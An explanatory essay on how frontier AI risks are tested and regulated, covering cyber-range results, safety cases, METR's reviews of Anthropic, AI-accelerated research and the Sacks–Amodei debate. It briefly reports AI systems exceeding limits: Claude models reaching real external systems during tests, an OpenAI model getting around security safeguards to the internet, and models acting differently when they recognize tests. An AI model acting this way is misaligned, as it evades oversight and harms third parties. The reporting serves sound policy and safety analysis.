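| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. They were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

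Even so, 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence. If the true success rate were 78%, 12 straight successes would happen only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably higher than that. A test like this can show that a model is dangerous, but failures are only weak evidence that a model is safe. By the same arithmetic, a model that failed all 12 runs could still have a success rate of up to 22%, and an attacker could run it again. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

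Another evaluator, the private firm Irregular, reached a more reassuring conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of the firm's simulated network attacks, but in only 52% of the challenges that required it to evade detection, and that it could not break into "fully hardened targets". The Zero Energy network was also hardened, yet the model beat it in every completed run. The two evaluators may both be right, since they used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition. Car crash tests leave less room for such disagreement because the standard specifies the wall, the speed and the dummy.

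The definition matters because OpenAI's own danger threshold depends on it. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out novel attacks "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". The institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. A "Critical" rating is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards but does not rule out release, and OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are strong enough.

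Zero Energy couldn't test those safeguards, since they were off. OpenAI gives one measurement of its own: Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but suppose each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 times would then succeed at least once with a probability of:

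1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The real danger could be lower than this, or higher if an attacker finds a trick that works reliably, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to measure it.

### Judging the risk of losing control

Testers can't check a model for loss of control the way they crash-test a car, because the failure that matters most may appear only in circumstances they haven't thought of. Developers therefore argue in writing that loss of control is unlikely. Engineers call a structured argument like this, with evidence for each step, a safety case.

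Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that shows up everywhere. Others concern whether monitoring and security would limit the damage if a model misbehaved. The report rates the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

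METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

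Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because they thought the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

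An assurance that depends on a model's limited abilities may not last long, because the developer's next model can usually do new things, whereas an airliner doesn't gain abilities after certification. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. The evaluation didn't produce a score. Anthropic and METR both rated the risk "low" but disagreed about how well the evidence supported that rating.

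### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

METR had much better access when it studied automated research at Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

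METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

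Anthropic's safety policy has a numerical threshold for this danger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Of the thresholds in the four risk areas, this one looks most like the limit of 700 for head injuries in cars.

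But the measurement is too imprecise for the threshold to work as a pass mark. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the results as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that this was plausible for the models of mid-July.

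Anthropic's own wording varied too. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

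A model can cross the threshold and still be safe to release. METR thought the July models might have crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The threshold is an early warning, and someone still has to decide what to do when a model crosses it.

Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the danger METR was measuring. It is also a good argument for a public regulator, which could examine such evidence in confidence, as the FAA examines a manufacturer's engineering data.

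### Biology

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let it help somebody make a real biological weapon. They have to use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems or experiments with harmless organisms, and then estimate what the results imply about a real attack. A high score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that an amateur could use it to grow a virus, which also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

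The public evidence on biology is correspondingly weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It based this change on its own judgment of its performance, not on a test score.

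A test at release could easily miss such a gap, just as approval of the 737 MAX's design could not catch the missing bolts. An authority would have to keep checking that the safeguards were working, and do so at the developer, where the classifiers run.

### Right once or right every time

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the reliability of today's AI agents lags far behind their abilities. Skorburg compares their abilities to a Ferrari's, but says most people would usually be better off with the reliability of a Corolla.

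Small error rates add up quickly in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it has about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of completing 20 steps without one. A company that wants to rely on AI would care much more about the 54% than the 97%.

When a model behaves inconsistently, its average test score can understate how serious a dangerous ability is and overstate how dependable a safeguard is. An attacker can discard failed attempts and needs only one success, while a safeguard has to work every time.

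There is much better evidence of reliability for self-driving cars than for general-purpose AI models. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, according to Skorburg. The company began with safety drivers in a small part of suburban Phoenix, where the weather was good and the roads were new, and expanded from there. Developers usually release general-purpose models to the public for a huge variety of tasks at once. These models have no obvious equivalent of injury crashes per mile, but a staged release would at least limit the harm from early mistakes.

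### Whether a law could rely on these tests

The cybersecurity results are the best argument that testing is ready to be required by law. A government institute designed a demanding test, had outside experts review it and got a clear answer for a few hundred dollars per run. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so requiring such a test need not delay a model by months. But the public did not see the results until two weeks after the model came out. A law could require the evaluator to report its results before the release.

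Outside evaluators have also shown that they can work inside competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld no other information important to its conclusions. This makes it hard to argue that developers can't share such information with outsiders, though four companies agreeing to one exercise is far from a permanent inspection system.

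Aviation also offers an argument for regulating AI before the science is complete. The FAA certifies aircraft software largely on evidence that it was developed carefully, because no test could confirm that it meets the one-in-a-billion failure target. An AI authority could likewise require careful documentation, independent review and a good explanation of how the safeguards work, but it wouldn't have a long safety record like aviation's to show that this approach works.

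Cotra supports outside evaluation in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), but she worries that people are discussing audits before the science is ready for them. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and AI companies do not usually make standardized claims about risk that evidence could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a more powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

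METR's earlier work supports her. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected it on the company's evidence alone. A law that required only a written safety argument might have produced the same weak document, and a less careful reviewer might have accepted it.

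Tests also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. The institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also become too easy to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Frontal crash tests, by contrast, have lasted for decades because the human skull does not change from year to year. If legislators wrote a particular AI test into law, developers might soon be running it only to comply.

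Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models were in tests built by an outside partner and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. A law that made such tests compulsory would also need rules for the laboratories.

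On balance, the evidence supports requiring tests but not certifying models as safe. A law could require developers to give qualified outsiders access before release, and to add stronger safeguards for any model that shows a dangerous ability. Anthropic's June proposal, which would make testing a legal duty but set no required score, is consistent with this. A rule that counts a model as safe because it failed to break into a network, or to complete some other dangerous task, would be much harder to justify.

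Better tests won't determine how much risk is acceptable. Concorde's regulators could start from a known accident rate, but calculating one for AI catastrophes would mean waiting for enough of them to happen. For now, AI developers choose their own thresholds and can change them, whereas a carmaker can't change the head injury limit its cars are tested against. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, possibly for good reasons.

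## The dispute over a "DMV for AI"

In August 2026, a rumor about Amodei's private ambitions set off a public argument over whether AI rules would restrain Anthropic or protect it from competitors. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, repeated the rumor on *All-In*, a podcast David Sacks co-hosts. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*, Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world".

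Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Baker took this to mean Amodei wanted only Anthropic and the US government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which has fed opposition to new data centers. Sacks called the vision "hubristic" and repeated his accusation that Anthropic was scaring the government into writing rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

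Anthropic denied that Amodei had said anything of the kind. Its communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked another Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, for correcting the story, but added that serious people in Silicon Valley believed it because it fit Amodei's public messaging. Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the quotation. Still, a remark relayed secondhand by unnamed people is poor evidence of what Amodei wants, and his published proposals are a better guide.

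Amodei replied on 15 August in two posts on X, a site he rarely uses. He rejected the idea that society must either distribute AI widely or let regulation concentrate it among a few companies and politicians, calling this a "false choice". He argued that good institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He said AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation because of scaling laws, the predictable improvement of models as developers add computing power. He also supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms.

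Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments that went back decades, according to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He did not think warnings from people like him were the main reason. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would help, but that advertisements promising AI would do so would not.

Sacks answered that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". He predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that this would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He said Amodei believed frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies believed it was "too powerful to centralize".

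The name is misleading because Sacks described a body much closer to the FAA. American DMVs test drivers but have no authority over car designs, and a carmaker doesn't need safety approval before selling a new model. On the *All-In* episode of 21 August, he compared the proposed body to the FAA, the drug regulator and the DMV, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

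### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Sacks had been making the accusation for almost a year. In October 2025, while he was still the White House's AI czar, he wrote in a post responding to Jack Clark that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

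Anthropic could sincerely want safer AI and still gain from a rule that its competitors found harder to afford. A safety evaluation costs roughly the same whether the developer is large or small, so it takes a bigger share of a small developer's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company earning $500 million would spend 4% of its revenue on it. Anthropic, whose annual revenue was running at $65 billion in August according to Kahn, would spend about 0.03%.

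Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited California's SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The law does reserve its heaviest duties for large companies, but he overstated the exemption, because smaller developers must still report serious incidents if their models exceed the law's compute threshold. He added that the federal testing he favored would be more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones, giving challengers an advantage.

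These exemptions deal with most of the problem for startups. They do less for a company that has just grown large enough to be covered, which may be the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. Under Anthropic's June framework, a developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development could be covered before earning anything. But $20 million in compliance costs would be only 2% of $1 billion. Compliance would have to cost far more than that to keep companies from competing at the frontier.

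Kahn defends regulation by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants. They must follow food safety and labor rules, which large chains can probably handle more easily than family businesses, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. He also repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop there faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he notes that California's new law has made this less true. The example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but cars and aircraft are a better test because restaurants are cheap to open compared with AI companies.

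### Who entered the car and aircraft industries

Kahn says regulation is not the main reason for concentration in the car industry. He gives no figures, but the industry's history largely supports him. Hundreds of companies made cars in the United States in the early twentieth century, but General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the market by the time Congress passed the safety act in 1966. Small manufacturers could not match the low costs of mass production, and most had disappeared long before federal safety standards existed.

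New competitors also entered the US market after 1966, including Honda and Hyundai, and Tesla, founded in 2003, grew into a major manufacturer. Honda and Hyundai were already established at home, so Tesla is better evidence of what a startup can afford. In 2008, NHTSA temporarily exempted Tesla's first car, the Roadster, from the newer airbag requirements in Standard No. 208 because complying would have caused the company substantial economic hardship. Fixed costs were a real problem for a newcomer even without pre-market safety approval, but a temporary exemption was enough to solve it.

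Approval costs are a heavier burden in aviation, especially for small aircraft. If it costs about $25 million to certify a private plane, a company that sells 100 of them has to recover $250,000 on each, compared with $25,000 for a company that sells 1,000. A newcomer must also pay its staff for years before it can deliver anything. Congress accepted a version of this criticism in the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, in which it blamed regulatory barriers for a lack of innovation in small planes and told the FAA to simplify its rules.

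For large airliners, the cost of developing and selling the aircraft matters more than the cost of certification. The Canadian manufacturer Bombardier spent over $5 billion on its C Series airliner and got it certified, but struggled to sell enough planes and handed control of the program to Airbus in 2018. Certification typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would have been a small part of the total. Airbus had entered a market led by American companies in the 1970s while meeting the FAA's requirements, but it had the backing of European governments.

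Nobody knows how many companies would have entered either industry without regulation, because those that never tried can't be counted. But scale explains more of the concentration in both cars and large airliners than regulation does. The same is probably true of frontier AI, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic became its leading American developers when no federal testing law kept others out.

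The cost argument therefore applies to both kinds of regulation, but much more strongly to aircraft-style approval. Small planes are the best example of the risk for AI. If legislators dropped the exemptions or let the tests become as elaborate as FAA certification, the rules could keep out companies that might otherwise have caught up.

### Delays and competition with China

The objection about delay applies to aircraft-style approval and, to a lesser extent, to European type approval. Under American car safety rules, only a manufacturer that wants an exemption has to wait for approval.

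A long wait would be especially expensive in AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in June that developers recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up and prices fall. If competitors need six months to catch up, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth of that period. Ball added that companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI services to practically the whole world.

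However, if every developer has to wait 30 days, competitors' models arrive 30 days later too. Each company then earns its money later but doesn't necessarily have less time to earn it. A company loses more if some competitors are exempt, or if officials review competitors' models faster than its own.

Approval delays also hurt users, because a model that is good at finding security flaws can't help defenders until it is approved. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but rarely notices the people who would have benefited from getting a safe one sooner. Amodei makes essentially the same argument about drugs in his June essay, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss it when Sacks applies it to AI.

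Whether queues form depends largely on staffing. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for about eleven weeks to study one danger at Anthropic. Suppose an authority put the same effort into each of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, for 100 models a year:

2.5 people × 11 weeks × 4 dangers × 100 models = 11,000 weeks of work

If each specialist works 46 weeks a year, the authority needs about 240 of them, far fewer than the roughly 1,300 people in the FAA's certification service. Hiring them would be hard, since AI companies want the same experts and can usually pay more. Eleven weeks is also a long time for a model that may lead the field for only six months. The authority would have to start during training, as the FAA starts before a new aircraft is finished, and leave only the final tests for the end. The UK's AI Security Institute needed four days to test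 GPT-6.2 Astra for cyberattacks.

Sacks's warning about China gained force on 16 July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website or app that users see). It also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote the next day, complaining about bans on data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models in advance.

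But Kimi K3 caught up while American developers still needed no such approval, so approval rules can't be why they lost their lead. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that too much American regulation is the reason. He suggests that the United States consider working with China on AI instead of starting a new cold war. Still, Kimi K3 shows that the American lead is small, which leaves less room for delay.

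The effect of an approval delay depends on its length. If American models are six months ahead and each waits one month for approval, customers would see a five-month lead. Developers could train the next model while they waited, though perhaps a little more slowly because revenue would arrive later, so the lead would not shrink by another month with each new model. A six-month review would eliminate the lead customers see, and the five to nine years the FAA takes with a new aircraft type would be absurd for an AI model.

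Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means. In a July statement published by Anthropic, he argued that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. He also wanted action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. He believes distillation can bring Chinese companies within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips, but can't take them past it.

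Amodei kept this position in his November essay, writing that the United States should coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. He ruled out stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His June framework would also require developers to protect their models' weights from theft, another way a foreign competitor could catch up.

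This answer is reasonable if the controls slow China by at least as much as the reviews slow the United States. However, Kimi K3 got very close to the frontier despite export controls. Amodei can attribute this to smuggling and distillation, but then his plan depends on the government stopping two practices that it had not yet managed to stop.

Kahn also replies to Sacks that China already has stricter AI laws than the United States in some areas, such as the labeling of AI-generated content. This shows that Beijing is willing to regulate AI, but labeling is very different from holding back a powerful model. Kahn adds that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. That is a better comparison, though the American government wasn't relying on private companies to sell nuclear material to pay for the next generation of weapons.

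### Models that anyone can download

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic wants to get rid of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to scare politicians "so that open-source models are regulated out of existence", according to Rogelberg. Meta published open models, so it had an interest in the outcome too.

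The suspicion returned in July 2026, after Kimi K3. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict the models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

Amodei responded that Anthropic had never supported a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. He did think open models might be more dangerous than closed ones, because it is hard to monitor their use or add lasting safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed,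 to go through the same mandatory safety tests.

Sacks predicts that such tests would amount to a ban, because regulators would apply standards that open models by design can't meet. He is partly right. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests with a filter on its own servers and suspend suspicious accounts, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards. An evaluator would therefore have to judge an open model mainly by what it can do without them, and it could fail a test that a closed model passes, even if both are equally good at helping someone make a virus.

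Below that level of danger, both models would pass, and Amodei would exempt weaker models entirely. His proposal would in effect ban publishing the weights of only the most dangerous models. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the danger is real. Amodei argues that biology strongly favors attackers, since a capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a virus, while vaccines and other defenses take years to produce and distribute. The companies' letter argued that open access makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. This is often true of software, where defenders can use the same model to fix the flaws it finds, but it is less convincing for biological viruses.

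Amodei does not want regulators to decide in advance that open models are too dangerous. He mentions new training methods that may make them safer, including some researched by Anthropic and AE Studio. Chamath Palihapitiya, another host of *All-In*, points out that outsiders can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. That access should make an open model easier to test, but it doesn't help if the test finds a serious danger.

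Car-style regulation suits open models badly because it relies on recalls, which can't reach downloaded copies. This is a good argument for aircraft-style approval, which at least gives the authority a chance to test a model and act before the weights are public.

Neither system works on developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Axios notes that US regulators can't directly control a Chinese company's release of an open model. They could stop an American developer from publishing a similar one, but American businesses might then use the Chinese model. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thinks it might agree, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. Until it does, compulsory tests would disadvantage American open-weight developers and leave part of the danger in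 place.

### Who should write the rules

The conservative website The Patriot Post doubts that the government is competent to run even well-designed AI tests. Its article *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), published on 3 December, asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules and why officials would be better at judging AI than the people who build it. The article quotes his admissions that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them. It also objects to the comparison with aviation, where the government has decades of experience studying why planes crash.

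This is a fair criticism of any system in which an authority certifies models as safe, and it applies more to aircraft-style approval than to car-style rules. But if nobody understands the models well, developers' own assurances are unreliable too. An outside reviewer can notice that a developer's evidence is weak without knowing more than the developer, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research. The reviewer also has no product to sell, but it needs enough expertise of its own, as the 737 MAX showed.

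Constantin's (2026) *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* reports that Sacks wants product liability lawsuits, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. It adds that strict liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December. The day after that article appeared, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted Sacks as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Anthropic had also preferred deterrence to advance enforcement when it tried to change California's SB 1047 in 2024.

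Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without making them wait for approval, and it leaves safety decisions to the company that knows the product best. Its main weakness is that courts act after the harm. A developer can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters, especially for a small company. Car manufacturers face lawsuits as well as safety standards and recalls, and there is no obvious reason AI developers could not face both lawsuits and regulation.

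Noah (2026) makes a different criticism in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks worries that large companies will obtain rules too expensive for others to follow. Companies that write their own rules could also make them too weak, by choosing tests that they already pass. Either problem could arise under car-style or aircraft-style regulation, since both depend on somebody writing good standards.

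The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September is open to both objections. Sacks considers FINRA a bad model because he thinks it protects big financial firms from startups. Amodei supported a FINRA-like body in August, although Anthropic had warned in 2024 that industry-led groups might favor large companies. FINRA operates under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, whereas the three AI companies intended to run their version without government oversight.

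## The five principles of November 2026 and the bills in Congress

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay with five principles for a federal AI law. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what the law would contain:

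- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, with a government power to block releases, internal use and training
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee
- a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement
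- limits on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains.

Amodei's April and June proposals dealt mainly with releasing models. Under the November principles, the government could also stop a company from training a model, and every frontier company would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei still compares his proposals to aviation and drug regulation, according to The Patriot Post, but the comparison now fits only some of them.

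### From June to November

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress had become extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so safety work could keep up. He proposed putting evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and working with China on safety.

A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which leaked in October, was much more limited. It would have let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make dangerous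 models legally harder to block than they already were. This is plausible, since the administration had effectively blocked two Anthropic models in June with its existing powers.

The word "imminent" could have excluded some foreseeable risks. If a model could help a group develop a virus over a year, for example, a court might not consider the risk imminent. In November Amodei asked for a power to act against any "unacceptable risk to the public", which is a much lower bar. He also wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

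Hashim thought the October draft showed that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. A kinder explanation is that the company wrote it for a Republican Congress, and the midterm elections then gave both chambers to the Democrats. Either way, Anthropic lobbied in October for weaker rules than its chief executive called for in his essay six weeks later, and legislators have good reason to ask which position the company will support when they write the details.

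The Patriot Post objects that the new principles would let the government stop a company just for failing to meet an agency's safety standards, without showing any imminent danger. This is true, but the FAA can likewise refuse to certify an airliner without showing that it is about to crash. The objection is stronger where an agency has no good standards yet, as in much of AI.

### Rules before release

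OpenAI's experience in September is a good argument for rules that apply before release. The company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A law that applied only at release would not have covered that model. A company can also use an unreleased model for AI research, so the public might never see the model that did the most to speed up progress.

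Aviation has a partial equivalent. A manufacturer agrees with the FAA early on what evidence its design will need, and a prototype needs an experimental certificate before it can fly. But the FAA can't forbid Boeing to design an aircraft, and has little reason to, since an aircraft that hasn't been built can't hurt anyone. American carmakers don't need approval at any stage of design.

A good risk assessment would be hard to do at the start of training because there is no model to test. The company would have to predict the new model's abilities from earlier models and the computing power it planned to use. A government that blocked a training run at that point would be relying on such a forecast, and Cotra doubts that anyone can predict the risk confidently even a few months ahead. Tests at checkpoints during training would give the government firmer evidence. Amodei proposed such tests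 to the Senate in 2023, but the idea of regulating training had largely disappeared from his proposals by April 2026.

Incident disclosure has clear counterparts in the car and aviation industries, where regulators already learn from reports of defects and nonfatal failures. Amodei would let companies give the most sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators. How much companies would disclose depends on what counts as a serious incident, which Anthropic defined narrowly in June.

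### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei modeled the embedded evaluators on bank supervision, according to Parekh. Supervisors can follow a large bank's decisions as it makes them, while an outsider reading a report every six months sees mostly what the company chose to write down. Under Anthropic's June proposal, evaluators would have worked mainly from such reports, though they would also have had access to models and received answers to their questions.

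METR tried a similar arrangement during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Employee-like access would probably remove most of the limits METR faced on using internal systems and unreleased models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Car regulation has no real counterpart to outside evaluators working inside a company, but aviation regulation does. The FAA put more inspectors into Boeing's factories after the door plug accident. Outside evaluators would be more independent than the Boeing employees who certified much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Still, evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may come to see its problems as its employees do, or hope to get a job there. A law could reduce these risks by requiring evaluators to rotate between companies and to wait before joining one.

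### The speed limit on self-improvement

AI developers already use AI to speed up research, and Amodei does not propose to ban this. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he considers dangerous. One way would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Parekh cites Reuters as reporting that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

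The effect of a wait depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which the company could go on using. If the company would otherwise use the new model for T days before finishing the next, a wait of w days costs it this share of its research in that time:

share lost = (w / T) × (1 − a / b)

Here a is the speed of research with the old model and b the speed with the new one, both compared with people working without AI. With T at 180 days, the losses would be:

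| Speed with old and new model | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 2 times | 1.6% | 10% |
| 2 and 10 times | 6.2% | 40% |

The speeds are invented, but the top row is probably closer to late 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, a short wait would make little difference. A wait would matter much more if, as Amodei fears, each model were far better at research than the last. In the extreme case, where a model could build its successor overnight, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations a year, but a 90-day wait would allow only four.

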